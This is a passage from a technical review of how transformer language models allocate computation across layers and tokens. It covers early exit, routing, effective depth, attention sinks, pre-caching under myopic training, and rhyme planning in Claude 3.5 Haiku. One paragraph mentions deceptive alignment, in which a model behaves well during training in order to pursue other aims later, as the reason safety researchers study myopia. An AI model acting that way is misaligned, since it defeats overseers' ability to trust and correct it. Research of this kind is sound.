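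Some later work keeps the loops but treats halting as optional. *CHASE* (2026) first trains models with exactly four loops, then attaches a halting unit. *LT2* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the attention in looped transformers with more efficient versions. It uses a fixed number of loops throughout pre-training and cites Ouro as the precedent. Ouro's pre-training also computed every loop for every token and used the halting unit only to weight each loop's loss.

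## Early exit, layer skipping and the use of depth in language models

Most language models have no loops or halting unit. Each layer has its own weights, and every token passes through every layer once. Engineers can still shorten a pass with early exit, in which the system converts the hidden state at an intermediate layer into scores for the next token, picks a token from those scores and skips the remaining layers. The output is unchanged when the intermediate layer already favours the token that the last layer would have produced.

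### Stopping when the prediction looks settled

In *Confident Adaptive Language Modeling*, Schuster, Fisch and colleagues (2022) developed a version of early exit called CALM. They used a T5 model with an eight-layer decoder and trained every layer to predict the next token, giving later layers more weight in the loss.

To see how much computation could be saved, they first tested an ideal rule that exits at the earliest layer whose top token matches the last layer's. On summaries of news articles, it used an average of 1.53 layers per token, and the quality score fell only from 38.32 to 38.24. This rule is impractical because checking for a match means running all eight layers, so a real system needs a signal available at the layer where it might stop.

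CALM tried three measures of confidence. The first is the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, so probabilities of 0.80 and 0.05 give a confidence of 0.75. The second is the similarity between the current layer's hidden state and the previous layer's, on the theory that once the state stops changing, later layers will change it little. The third is the output of a small classifier that Schuster and colleagues trained to predict whether the current layer's top token matches the final layer's. The probability gap generally needed the fewest layers. Similarity between layers often did worse than giving every token the same number of layers.

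The token exits once the signal passes a threshold, which CALM derives from a tolerance that the user chooses. For example, the user may require that the output differ from the full model's by no more than 0.1 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. CALM starts with a strict threshold, measures the average difference $\hat{E}$ on $n$ sample prompts and lowers the threshold step by step for as long as a statistical test is passed. In its simplest form, the test requires

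$$e^{-2n(\delta - \hat{E})^2} \le 0.05$$

where $\delta$ is the tolerance and $\hat{E}$ is below it. With 1,000 prompts and a tolerance of 0.1, an average difference of 0.05 gives 0.007, which passes. A difference of 0.07 gives 0.17, which fails, so CALM would keep the previous threshold. This guarantees, with 95% probability, that the average difference on new prompts of the same kind stays within the tolerance.

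CALM used 5.73 layers per token on the summaries at a tolerance of 0.1, and 2.62 at a tolerance of 0.25. The weights and the signal were the same, so the difference came entirely from the user's tolerance. The model outputs a probability, and an engineer's rule outside the network turns it into a decision to stop.

Confidence is also only a partial guide to whether more computation would help. If a layer's high confidence in a prediction is justified, later layers can improve it only slightly. But low confidence does not mean that later layers would improve it much, because some tokens, such as the digits of a new random ID number, are unpredictable at any depth.

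### When confidence misleads

In *One Size Does Not Fit All*, Kaplan (2026) applied early exit to models that had not been trained for it. He left their weights unchanged and fitted a readout, a matrix that translates the hidden state at an intermediate layer into the form the model's output step expects. The system exits at that layer if the readout gives its top token a probability above a threshold, and otherwise runs the remaining layers.

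The threshold depended heavily on what people asked the model. Kaplan required 90% of the tokens that exited early to be likely under the full model. For a 28-layer model exiting at layer 14, a threshold of 0.30 was enough on arithmetic word problems, while explanations in Chinese needed 0.98. At these thresholds, 96.4% of tokens exited early on arithmetic and 7.6% in Chinese. An operator who did not know what users would ask would have to use 0.98 for everything, and the share of arithmetic tokens exiting early would fall to 50.4%.

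The signal directs computation to places where it helps. Kaplan used a smaller model to compare the confidence rule with a fixed schedule that ran the full network on every second or fourth token. He scored the text by perplexity, which is lower when the full model assigns the text a higher probability. At half the full computation, the perplexity was 14.4 with the schedule and 3.2 with the confidence rule, compared with 1.70 for the unmodified model.

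Three models each solved all 60 arithmetic problems when run in full, but only 10, 12 and 28 with early exit at a threshold of 0.7. Asked for the mileage of a car that travels 75 miles on 5 gallons, one of them wrote a plausible introduction and then "Miles: 1000". Kaplan points out that perhaps five of the roughly two hundred tokens in a response contain the answer, so errors there barely affect an average over all tokens. A rule based on the value of computation would give those five tokens more layers because a mistake in them ruins the response, but the confidence rule has no information about how much a mistake matters.

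Other methods stop when the hidden state converges instead of when the prediction is confident. In *ADEPT* (Yoo, Malla and colleagues, 2026), a token exits once its hidden state points in nearly the same direction as the sum of its states at earlier layers. The engineers calibrate the threshold to a computing budget, so they set how much computation to save and the signal determines where to save it. Kaplan's results raise some doubt about convergence in general. He found that similarity between adjacent layers had a rank correlation of between −0.12 and +0.11 with whether the early token was acceptable, which makes it useless as an exit signal. His test doesn't directly cover ADEPT, which compares the hidden state against many layers and adds a trained module that estimates the final hidden state.

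### A router with a fixed quota

Training can also take over part of the decision. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), some layers process only a fixed number of tokens from each text, and a trained router picks which ones. The router multiplies each token's hidden state $x_i$ by a list of learned weights $w$ to get a score $r_i = w^\top x_i$. The $k$ tokens with the highest scores go through the layer, and the rest skip it:

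$$x_i \leftarrow \begin{cases} x_i + r_i\, f_i(\tilde{X}) & \text{if } r_i \text{ is among the top } k \\ x_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $f_i$ is the update from the layer's attention and feedforward parts, and $\tilde{X}$ is the set of selected tokens. Because the score multiplies the update, ordinary training on next-token prediction also trains the router, without labels marking tokens as easy or hard.

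In the best setting, every other layer processed only 256 of 2,048 tokens (12.5%), while the layers in between processed all of them. One such model with 220 million parameters slightly outperformed the best standard model trained with the same total computation, and it ran each training step over 60% faster. When Raposo and colleagues selected tokens at random instead, the models did far worse than standard ones. The router had therefore learned something about which tokens benefit from a layer.

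Mixture-of-Depths goes further than early exit towards letting the network allocate its own computation, because a trained part of the network produces the scores that determine which tokens a layer processes. Engineers still set the total, so during training a difficult text gets exactly as much computation as a trivial one, and the scores determine how it is divided among the tokens within each text. This quota causes a problem when the model generates text, because whether a token is in the top $k$ depends on later tokens that do not exist yet. Raposo and colleagues solved this by training a small predictor, which was at least 97% accurate, to identify whether a token would be in the top $k$.

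It is less clear what the router responds to. In a preliminary analysis, the model's predictions tended to be more uncertain for tokens that went through more layers, which again indicates difficulty more than gain. Later tokens also cannot attend to a token at a layer it skipped, so a high score may mean that the token's own prediction needs more computation or that later predictions will need the token.

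### When predictions settle

A standard transformer cannot exit early or skip layers, but how much each layer affects the result can vary. Researchers have looked for this variation by reading predictions from the intermediate layers.

The simplest tool is the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an earlier hidden state. A tuned lens first passes the state through a trained translation, as Kaplan's readout does. In a 24-layer model, Kaplan found that the layer 12 state gave an acceptable token at most 1.4% of the time without translation and 61% to 78% of the time with it.

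In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used tuned lenses on four models with up to 8 billion parameters to find the first layer at which the token the model eventually predicted ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, this happened around layer 5 on average for determiners such as "the", and closer to layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. When Pythia recalled a fact with a three-token answer, such as "New York City", the first token emerged around layer 27, the second around layer 20 and the third around layer 12.

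Gupta and colleagues conclude that models use their depth according to the complexity of the prediction, but another of their findings suggests a simpler explanation for why function words appear to settle early. At Pythia's first layer, over 75% of the top predictions are among the ten most frequent tokens in English text, compared with about a third of its final predictions. Nearly 80% of these early predictions later change. The early layers seem to predict a common word by default. If a network predicted "the" at every layer up to layer 20 and only then worked out the real answer, the lens would show it settling at layer 1 whenever the answer happened to be "the", even though the network did its work at layer 20 as usual. Gupta and colleagues also measured the last time the token reaches the top rank, but this does not rule out the simpler explanation.

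Defaulting to common tokens is a less likely explanation for the multi-token facts, since "City" is not among the most frequent tokens. But "City" is easy to predict once "New York" is in the text. The result shows that easier predictions become readable earlier, which engineers can use for early exit. It doesn't show that the remaining layers do less, or that anything in the network responds to the prediction settling.

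### Do harder problems use more layers?

A stricter test holds the kind of task fixed and increases its difficulty. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, measured each layer's importance by skipping it and recording how much the later layers' computations changed at later tokens. They summarised the result in a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

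$$d = \frac{\sum_l l\, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

If layers 10, 20 and 30 had importances $e_l$ of 2, 1 and 1, the score would be 17.5. If a model relied more on its late layers for harder problems, the score would rise with difficulty. Csordás and colleagues, who worked mainly with Llama 3.1 70B, found no such rise, either with the difficulty level of problems in a mathematics test or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. They used 20 examples per level. Skipping a layer in the second half of the network affected the current prediction but generally had little effect on later tokens. The late layers appear mostly to refine the probabilities for the next token.

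Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended this to the Qwen2.5 models and to versions trained on DeepSeek-R1 outputs to reason at length. One of their measures compares each layer's update with the hidden state. In roughly the first half of the network, the updates mostly point against the existing state, which suggests that they erase or replace information. Later updates mostly reinforce the state. The table gives the layer at which this change occurs for everyday sentence completion (HellaSwag), school mathematics (GSM8K) and competition mathematics (AIME24).

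| Model | Layers | HellaSwag | GSM8K | AIME24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B, instruct | 28 | 16 | 20 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, instruct | 28 | 17 | 20 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, instruct | 48 | 27 | 32 | 30 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, instruct | 64 | 43 | 46 | 43 |
| R1 version, 7B | 28 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| R1 version, 14B | 48 | 26 | 30 | 30 |
| R1 version, 32B | 64 | 42 | 42 | 46 |

In all four instruct models, the change comes a few layers later on school mathematics than on sentence completion. It comes slightly earlier on competition problems than on school mathematics, even though competition problems are far harder, so the shift is probably due to the type of text and not the difficulty. The reasoning models do not use more of their depth per token either. Hu and colleagues attribute these models' better results to longer reasoning, and acknowledge that their own measures are somewhat unstable.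 For example, by another of these measures, the 1.5B reasoning model has an effective depth of 20 layers on sentence completion, 1 on school mathematics and 24 on competition problems.

Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026), in *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, suspected that averaging over many answer tokens had hidden a real effect. They gave models short family stories, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth", followed by a sentence to complete with Elizabeth's relation to Michael. The answer is always one token, so the model must compute it in a single forward pass. The stories require combining between 2 and 10 relations.

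With this setup, the logit lens showed the correct answer emerging several layers earlier for short chains than for long ones in several of the larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4-Reasoning. Most of the smaller models showed no such gap, but they were also poor at the task. Curth and colleagues then used activation patching, in which they changed one relation in a story, restored the original hidden state at a single layer and position, and checked whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, information generally moved out of the changed word's position at earlier layers, which gave the model more layers to combine it with the rest of the story.

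The effect was clearer in models trained on the task. When the researchers retrained all the weights of GPT-2 and Pythia models, the answers to longer chains emerged later in the network. But these models lost their general language ability, and their accuracy dropped on chains of 11 to 15 relations, which were longer than any in training. Models retrained only in their attention parts kept this ability and handled the longer chains. In these models, the lens showed little difference between short and long chains, but patching still showed a difference.

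The finding by Csordás and Hu that the use of depth does not change with difficulty does not hold for every task. But the variation Curth and colleagues found is modest, and it can be explained without a mechanism that regulates depth. If a network combines relations one after another, a chain of eight takes more consecutive layers than a chain of two.

There is also a reason to expect little variation. Training does not reward a standard transformer for finishing early, so it can spread its work over all its layers. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (2026) reports that small transformers did this on artificial data, where models with more layers stretched the same sequence of steps over the greater depth. Csordás and colleagues found signs of this in real models. When they predicted the hidden states of a 14-billion-parameter model from those of a 1.5-billion-parameter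 model, layers at the same relative depth matched best.

Training may be able to change how a model uses its depth. Csordás and colleagues trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems, and in the few examples they examined, later steps of a calculation used deeper layers. Models trained to predict only the answers used more of their layers on them than models that also had to predict the questions, perhaps because they used no capacity on unpredictable text. Fine-tuning a Llama model mostly failed to produce the same effect.

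A network can also vary what its layers compute while using all of them. *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* (2026) argues that extra depth helps only if the information one layer extracts from the text changes which information the next layer selects. In transformers trained on tasks with this dependence, patching the intermediate states changed which information the later layers selected. This is good evidence that the network's internal states causally affect which computation it performs, though a fixed rule such as "after finding A, look for B" would produce the same result.

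### Attention heads that switch off

The clearest case of a standard transformer doing less on some inputs involves its attention heads. Each layer has many heads, each with its own queries, keys and values. A head's weights over the tokens must add up to 1, so it can't attend to nothing. Many heads instead put almost all their weight on one token, usually the first in the text, which researchers call an attention sink. If the value at the sink is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the hidden state.

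Suppose an attention head puts 0.97 of its weight on the first token, whose value vector has length 0.1, and spreads the other 0.03 over tokens whose value vectors have length at most 5. This effectively turns the head off, because its output has length at most $0.97 \times 0.1 + 0.03 \times 5 \approx 0.25$, compared with up to 5 if it attended fully to one of the other tokens.

*Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) reports that one head in layer 16 of Llama 2 7B attends to the sink on text from Wikipedia but becomes active on computer code from GitHub. This head is off only for some inputs, whereas a head that was always off would simply be useless. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that removing heads with high sink scores has little effect on performance. That fits the idea that these heads contribute nothing while they attend to the sink, but it would also be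 true of heads that never do anything.

Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, showed that training can produce a switch of this kind. They trained a single attention head to output zero for tokens with a certain feature and copy all the others, so a head that was always off would fail. In the runs they tested, the head learned to make the marked tokens attend to a sink whose value was almost zero.

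They also showed that a head can use a sink to broadcast information instead of doing nothing. In a second task, the network had to add information from one token to all the others. It learned much the same attention pattern as before, but this time the value at the sink was as large as any other and carried the information to be broadcast. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in large vision transformers, which process images. In DINOv2-G, one group of sinks had values less than a fifth of the normal length, and another had values of normal length that gave every position nearly the same update.

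Interventions on these models confirmed the difference. Setting the value at a near-zero sink to exactly zero changed little, but giving the sink an ordinary value or preventing the head from attending to it disrupted the model's output. Adding a gate that lets a head scale down its own output eliminated the near-zero sinks and made the broadcasting ones more common. These results strongly support the idea that near-zero sinks serve as an off switch, at least in vision models.

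Another account attributes sinks to the architecture. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that sinks became steadily more common as the size of each head grew from 8 numbers to 128, probably because a larger head has more room to separate the sink's key from all the others. This explains when a head can form a sink but not what the sink is for, so sinks could still serve as an off switch. *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) gave each head a dedicated place to put unwanted weight, and some heads used it, while others kept using the first token. The first token may be useful to those heads, or the two places may have been equally good and the heads ended up using one.

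Checking a head's attention to the first token is therefore not enough to tell whether the head is off. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) notes that punctuation marks can also be sinks, and suggests looking for tokens with high attention and small value vectors.

Even when an attention head does learn to switch itself off, this saves no computation, because the network still calculates the head's queries, keys, values and weights, and then adds a vector close to zero. Switching off only prevents an unwanted change to the hidden state, whose limited width all heads share. An engineer can save the computation by removing the head, just as adding an early exit to T5 saves layers that the model would otherwise run on every token. In both cases, the engineer makes the decision to use less computation, by exploiting variation in the network's behaviour.

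## Preparing now for later tokens

A transformer uses the hidden state at each position to predict the next token, and attention also makes that state available to every later position. Part of a forward pass could therefore compute something that helps only later predictions. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, called this pre-caching and tested whether next-token training produces it.

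### How later losses train earlier positions

Training on next-token prediction can reward a forward pass for helping with later predictions as well as its own. Training processes a whole passage at once and adds up the losses at all its positions. The hidden state at position 5 affects the loss at that position and also the losses at later positions, which attend to it.

Training adjusts the weights by following the gradient, which measures how much a small change in each weight would change the loss. To separate the two influences, imagine that each position $i$ has its own copy $\theta_i$ of the weights, and let $\ell_j$ be the loss at position $j$. The gradient for the shared weights $\theta$ is then

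$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_i + \sum_i \sum_{j>i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The first sum covers the effect of each position's computation on its own prediction, and the second covers its effect on later predictions. Suppose a change in the weights raises the loss at one token by 0.01 and lowers it at each of the next three by 0.005. The total loss falls by 0.005, so training favours the change even though it worsens the immediate prediction.

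Wu and colleagues found that in Pythia-410M, an open language model with 410 million parameters, the first sum had the greater magnitude throughout training, even though the second has more terms. For a passage of 64 tokens, the first sum has 64 terms and the second has 2,016.

### Pre-caching, breadcrumbs and myopic training

Researchers can often use a probe to read information about later tokens from a hidden state, but this does not show that the network pre-caches, because the probe could find the same information if it did not. A model reading a recipe may infer that the recipe is for bread because this helps it predict the next word, and the same information will still help fifty words later. Wu and colleagues call this explanation breadcrumbs. On this account, the features that best serve the present prediction also best serve later ones, so later positions reuse what earlier positions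 computed.

Myopic training can tell the two apart. It drops the second sum from the gradient and leaves the forward pass unchanged. Later positions still attend to earlier ones and can learn what to read from them, but no training signal pushes the earlier hidden states to become more useful to later positions. The resulting weights $\tilde\theta$ should satisfy

$$\tilde\theta \in \arg\min_\theta \sum_i \ell_i(\tilde\theta, \dots, \tilde\theta, \theta)$$

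The weights $\tilde\theta$ are the best weights for the present position, given that all earlier positions used them too. Wu and colleagues proved that myopic training reaches such weights under certain mathematical conditions, but real networks do not meet all of these conditions.

The myopia gap is the loss of the best myopic model minus the loss of the best ordinary one. It measures how much pre-caching can lower the loss beyond what breadcrumbs achieve, so a small gap means breadcrumbs are enough. The gap depends on the architecture and dataset, so it doesn't show how much a particular trained model gives up on the current prediction to help with later tokens. Wu and colleagues measure that with the local myopia bonus. They keep the trained model's hidden states at earlier positions and calculate how much better the current prediction could be if the current pass were used only for that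 prediction.

### A task that requires preparation

To check that a transformer can learn to pre-cache at all, Wu and colleagues designed a task that is very hard without it. At each step $n$, the network receives a random number $x_n$ and a switch $z_n$, which is 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0. It has to output

$$y_n = \begin{cases} \sin(10x_{n-1}) + \dots + \sin(10x_{n-10}) & \text{if } z_n = 1 \\ x_n & \text{if } z_n = 0 \end{cases}$$

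The value $\sin(10x_n)$ is never part of the answer at step $n$, but it may be needed at any of the next ten steps. The network has only two layers. If the first layer computes one sine at each position, the second can collect and add ten of them. Otherwise, the second layer has to compute all ten sines at once from the raw numbers, which is far harder with the same number of weights.

| $p$ | Chance that a given sine is ever needed | Loss, ordinary training | Loss, myopic training |
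|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 65% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 97% | 0.003 | 1.03 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

The losses are divided by $p$ because only that share of the steps requires sines. A model that always outputs zero scores 1.26, so the myopic models learned little or nothing about the sines. Probes showed that the ordinary models computed each sine at its own position in the first layer. The hidden state after that layer contained the sine for its own position but none of the earlier ones, which appeared only after the second layer. The probes could not have computed the sines themselves, because they could only take weighted sums and $x_n$ has almost no correlation with $\sin(10x_n)$.

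At $p = 0.01$, the network learned to compute the sines even though about nine in ten are never used. The first layer had little else to do, so the task shows that training can produce pre-caching, but not that a network will make its present prediction worse to do it.

Preparing for later tokens also helps models multiply. Wu and colleagues trained models with the architecture of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, to multiply numbers of up to eight digits. When multiplying a four-digit number by an eight-digit one, the ordinary model was right 99% of the time and the myopic model 26%.

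### The myopia gap in language

The gap was much smaller for natural language. Wu and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 with 124 million parameters from scratch on 4.6 million passages of 64 tokens. They measured loss as the average negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the correct token.

| Model | Hidden states available from earlier positions | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Trained for present and later predictions | 3.28 |
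| Myopic | Trained only for the prediction at their own position | 3.40 |
| Locally myopic | Supplied by the finished ordinary model | 3.26 |
| No past | None | 5.33 |

The myopia gap is 0.12, so the ordinary model typically gave the correct token a probability about 13% higher than the myopic model did. Access to the past lowered the loss by 2.05 in the ordinary model and by 1.93 in the myopic one, so the myopic model kept about 94% of the benefit without any training to prepare for later tokens. The locally myopic model, which could devote every pass to the next token, improved on the ordinary model's loss by only 0.02, so the ordinary model apparently gave up very little present accuracy.

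Even so, the trade-off was visible on text from books. The myopic model did better on the first few tokens, when there is little earlier text to draw on, and worse after that. The short training passages may also have kept the gap small, since preparation could help with at most 63 later tokens.

To test whether the gap depends on size, Wu and colleagues took pretrained Pythia models with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters and continued training them on 640 million tokens, using either ordinary or myopic training. From 70 million parameters upwards, the gap widened as the models grew, and the researchers concluded that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. But the models had already been through ordinary training, so part of the gap may reflect how much myopic training disrupted each model and how far it recovered, rather than how much a model of that size needs pre-caching.

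An earlier experiment avoided this problem. In the Alignment Forum post *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, janus (2023) describes training four ordinary and four myopic transformers with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters. The myopic models performed only minimally worse at the smallest size, and the gap grew with size. janus gives no figures and warns against treating the result as strong evidence, but it agrees with the Pythia trend.

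No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have repeated myopic training on a model above 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. The closest to a replication is *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026), which trained tiny transformers on simple children's stories and found a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. That gap is six times the one for GPT-2, although the trend with model size suggests it should be smaller. The two studies used different data and different methods. In the version of myopic training that Rofin and colleagues describe, later losses also cannot adjust how earlier hidden states are turned into keys and values. Wu and colleagues allowed this, so their myopic models had more freedom to learn how to use earlier tokens.

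Grammar did not seem to depend on pre-caching, since probes recovered parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well from both kinds of model. Pre-caching did contribute to a feature that tracks how far into the story a token is.

### Myopic predictions and non-myopic effort

AI safety researchers are interested in myopia because it might prevent deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during training so that it can pursue other aims later. A model that gives no weight to the future would have no reason to do this. The forum post *simulator framing and confusions about llms* discusses the claim that GPT-style transformers are "purely myopic", though its author doubted that anyone else believed it.

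The main argument against the claim is that training pushes a model to output the best prediction it has found, but not to use all its capacity to find that prediction. A deliberately bad prediction can't help later positions, because during training they receive the real text as input, not the model's predictions. However, using some capacity for later tokens instead of the current prediction may lower the total loss by more.

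janus makes this argument from the gradient and adds that thinking about the future is different from valuing it. A model predicting the next move in a chess game has to consider later moves even if only the next token counts. janus also expects the division of effort to vary from token to token, so that when the next token is easy to predict, the model will use most of its computation to prepare for later ones.

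In a comment on the post, the researcher Caspar Oesterheld gave a simple model of the trade-off. One component, $f$, reads an input $x$ and summarises it. A second, $g_1$, predicts $z_1$ from the summary, and a third, $g_2$, predicts $z_2$ from the summary and the true value of $z_1$. Only the loss on $z_1$ trains $g_1$, so training does not push $g_1$ to distort its prediction to improve that of $g_2$. Both losses train $f$, so if the summary is too small to serve both predictions fully, training will reduce accuracy on $z_1$ whenever this gains more on $z_2$. In the discussion that followed, Oesterheld pointed out that the conflict would disappear with unlimited capacity.

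The standard example from real networks is the previous-token head, an attention head that records at each position which token came just before. Another kind of head, the induction head, uses these records to continue repeated patterns. If "Mrs Dalloway" appeared earlier in a text and the current token is "Mrs", an induction head attends to the position whose record contains "Mrs". The token at that position is "Dalloway", which the head then predicts. According to the forum argument, the record does little for the prediction at the position that stores it and exists mainly for later positions to use.

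In ordinary text, however, the previous token is often useful immediately. Seeing "New" before "York" makes "City" more likely to come next. A previous-token head could therefore develop because it improves present predictions, and leave its records as breadcrumbs. Rofin and colleagues removed this possibility with an artificial task. The first half of each sequence is random, and the second half consists of whichever tokens most often followed the token "A" in the first half. The network has to record at each position whether the preceding token was "A", but during the random half this record can't improve any prediction. Ordinary models learned the task and myopic models did not, so the losses at later positions are needed to create a record that has no present use.

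### Separating the two jobs

If predicting the next token and preparing for later ones compete for the same hidden state, a network should improve when each has its own. *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis* (Monea, Godey and colleagues, 2026) tested this by inserting a placeholder after every token. The model predicts the next token at the placeholder, which positions more than 64 tokens later cannot attend to. All later positions can attend to the hidden state at the token itself.

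The separated models had a lower loss at all five sizes tested, and the improvement grew from 0.042 at 53 million parameters to 0.068 at 1.7 billion. Almost all of that growth came from the extra step of computation that the placeholders give the model. Monea and colleagues tested this by training control models with the same extra step, in which a single hidden state did both jobs. The separated models beat these controls by about 0.02 at every size, so the results don't suggest that the conflict gets worse with scale.

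This is compatible with the widening myopia gap in the Pythia models. That gap measures how much preparation helps, while the benefit of separation measures how much preparation interferes with prediction when both happen in the same place. Preparation could help more in larger models without interfering more with prediction.

Kim (2026), in *Which State Should Prediction Read?*, went further and gave the two jobs separate weights. One stack of layers, the state tower, processes the text without making predictions. A second stack, the prediction tower, reads from the first and predicts the next token. With the same computation and number of parameters (not counting the vocabulary tables), the basic version had a loss of 2.838, compared with 2.865 for an ordinary transformer, and this difference of 0.027 is close to the estimate from Monea's controls. Another version, in which every prediction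 layer reads the top of the state tower, reached 2.801. Its advantage over ordinary transformers narrowed to 0.042 at 327 million parameters, the largest size at which the two were compared.

The previous-token heads ended up mostly in the state tower. The strongest one there put 71% to 89% of its attention on the preceding token, depending on the model, compared with 17% to 39% for the strongest in the prediction tower. When Kim disabled the three strongest in the state tower, the loss on tokens that complete a repeated pattern rose by 0.095 to 0.202, compared with at most 0.020 for control heads. This supports the forum's account of what the heads are for, but the prediction tower can also read the record at its own position, so the record may also help with the current prediction.

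### What optimal prediction already requires

A result from computational mechanics, a branch of physics concerned with prediction, suggests that separate preparation may often be unnecessary. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, group together all pasts that imply the same probabilities for the whole future. They call each group a causal state and prove that these states are the smallest representation that allows accurate prediction. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, a podcast interview, Riechers described a corollary of this work: predicting the next token as well as possible implies predicting the entire future as well as possible. The reason is that the probability of a longer continuation is a product of next-token probabilities:

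$$P(x_{t+1}, x_{t+2} \mid \text{past}) = P(x_{t+1} \mid \text{past}) \times P(x_{t+2} \mid \text{past}, x_{t+1})$$

The probability of a sequence is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a model that gets every next-token probability right also gets the probability of the whole sequence right. This favours the breadcrumbs explanation, because the state that a perfect next-token predictor already maintains contains everything the past implies about later tokens.

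*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) looked for such states in small transformers. One transformer was trained on data in which two random bits are followed by a third that is 1 if the first two differ. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but it is needed to predict the third. The trained network distinguished between histories that lead to the same next-token prediction but different later ones. Distances between its internal representations closely matched the distances between the states in the theory ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched the differences between next-token predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The match appeared only when the researchers combined the hidden states from all layers, so the network may discard these distinctions before it makes its prediction.

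The corollary supports breadcrumbs less strongly than it first seems. It concerns a predictor that is perfect at every position, whereas the breadcrumbs hypothesis is about what each position needs for its own prediction. In the example, a network trained to predict only the second bit could ignore the first. A transformer also doesn't have to carry the first bit forward, because it can attend to it again when predicting the third. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) argues on similar grounds that models with access to their whole input are unlikely to store much of it in any one hidden state. Finally, the theory describes the best possible prediction, but the current prediction and preparation for later ones conflict only when capacity is limited.

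A network can also acquire features with no present use in a simpler way. All positions share the same weights, so a feature that is useful at some positions tends to appear at others. Rofin and colleagues call this circuit sharing, and they measured it in a transformer trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. For squares that did not affect the next move, the estimated contribution of circuit sharing to the network's representation was between 2.93 and 9.91 on their scale, compared with 0.55 to 3.05 for pre-caching. Some of what looks like preparation may therefore be a side effect of sharing weights.

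Rofin and colleagues also examined a larger model, Gemma 2 2B, without retraining it. They removed individual features from its hidden states and compared the effect on later predictions with the effect on the next one. Features that mattered almost only for later predictions were disproportionately related to code and other formal text, as were features that mattered almost only for the next one. The features most useful for forecasting upcoming tokens tended to be ones that helped with the next prediction. The researchers consider this strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

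How far ahead a network's computation reaches also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that on artificial grammars, the computation before a token carried information mainly about the next few tokens, while on path-finding problems it carried information about much later ones. The paper interprets this difference as deliberate allocation of capacity to future outputs. But the right first step on a path usually depends on the rest of the route, so a network may work out the route just to predict that step. Similarly, a network writing a line of verse that has to end in a rhyme may work out the rhyme just to predict the next word.

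### Capacity, not time

A standard transformer does the same arithmetic at every position, so pre-caching allocates capacity rather than time. The network divides its attention heads, its feedforward parts and the numbers in its hidden state between predicting the next token and preparing for later ones.

Gradient descent may have settled on one way to divide computation between the current token and later ones. Training trades off present losses against later ones over millions of passages, and the trained model could then apply the same compromise to every text as a learned habit. For instance, a previous-token head may store its record even at the last position of a text, where no later token can use it.

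janus's prediction that models prepare more when the next token is easy would require the division to change with the input. The myopic experiments do not test this, because they compare separately trained models and not the same model on easy and hard tokens. Wu and colleagues suggest a system that would switch to a locally myopic model for especially important tokens or near the end of a text, where present accuracy matters more than preparation. The decision to stop preparing would then come from outside the network. A network that made this decision itself would shift capacity to the present prediction whenever it could tell that little text remained, and none of these experiments looked for such a shift.

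## Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

In a rhyming couplet, the end of the first line limits which words can end the second. A language model could write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reaches the end. Researchers call this improvisation. The model could also choose the ending first and write a line that leads up to it. Choosing the ending first would be the kind of preparation that researchers use myopic training to test for, but in a model that people actually use.

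### The carrot couplet

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Anthropic's small production model Claude 3.5 Haiku continues the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

The researchers worked with features, which are components of the model's computation that tend to be active for one recognisable concept. To find them, they trained a second network, called a transcoder, to imitate the model's feedforward parts using 30 million features, few of which are active at once. They then worked backwards from the word "rabbit" to see which features had contributed to it.

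Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for the sound at the end of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break token. These raised the probability of "rabbit" at the end of the second line.

The transcoder is an imperfect copy, so Lindsey and colleagues tested this by editing the features in Claude itself. When they suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit". The edit changed both the last word and the words before it. In the original line, the "rabbit" features had activated features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like". With "rabbit" suppressed, the model wrote a phrase that could end in "habit" instead.

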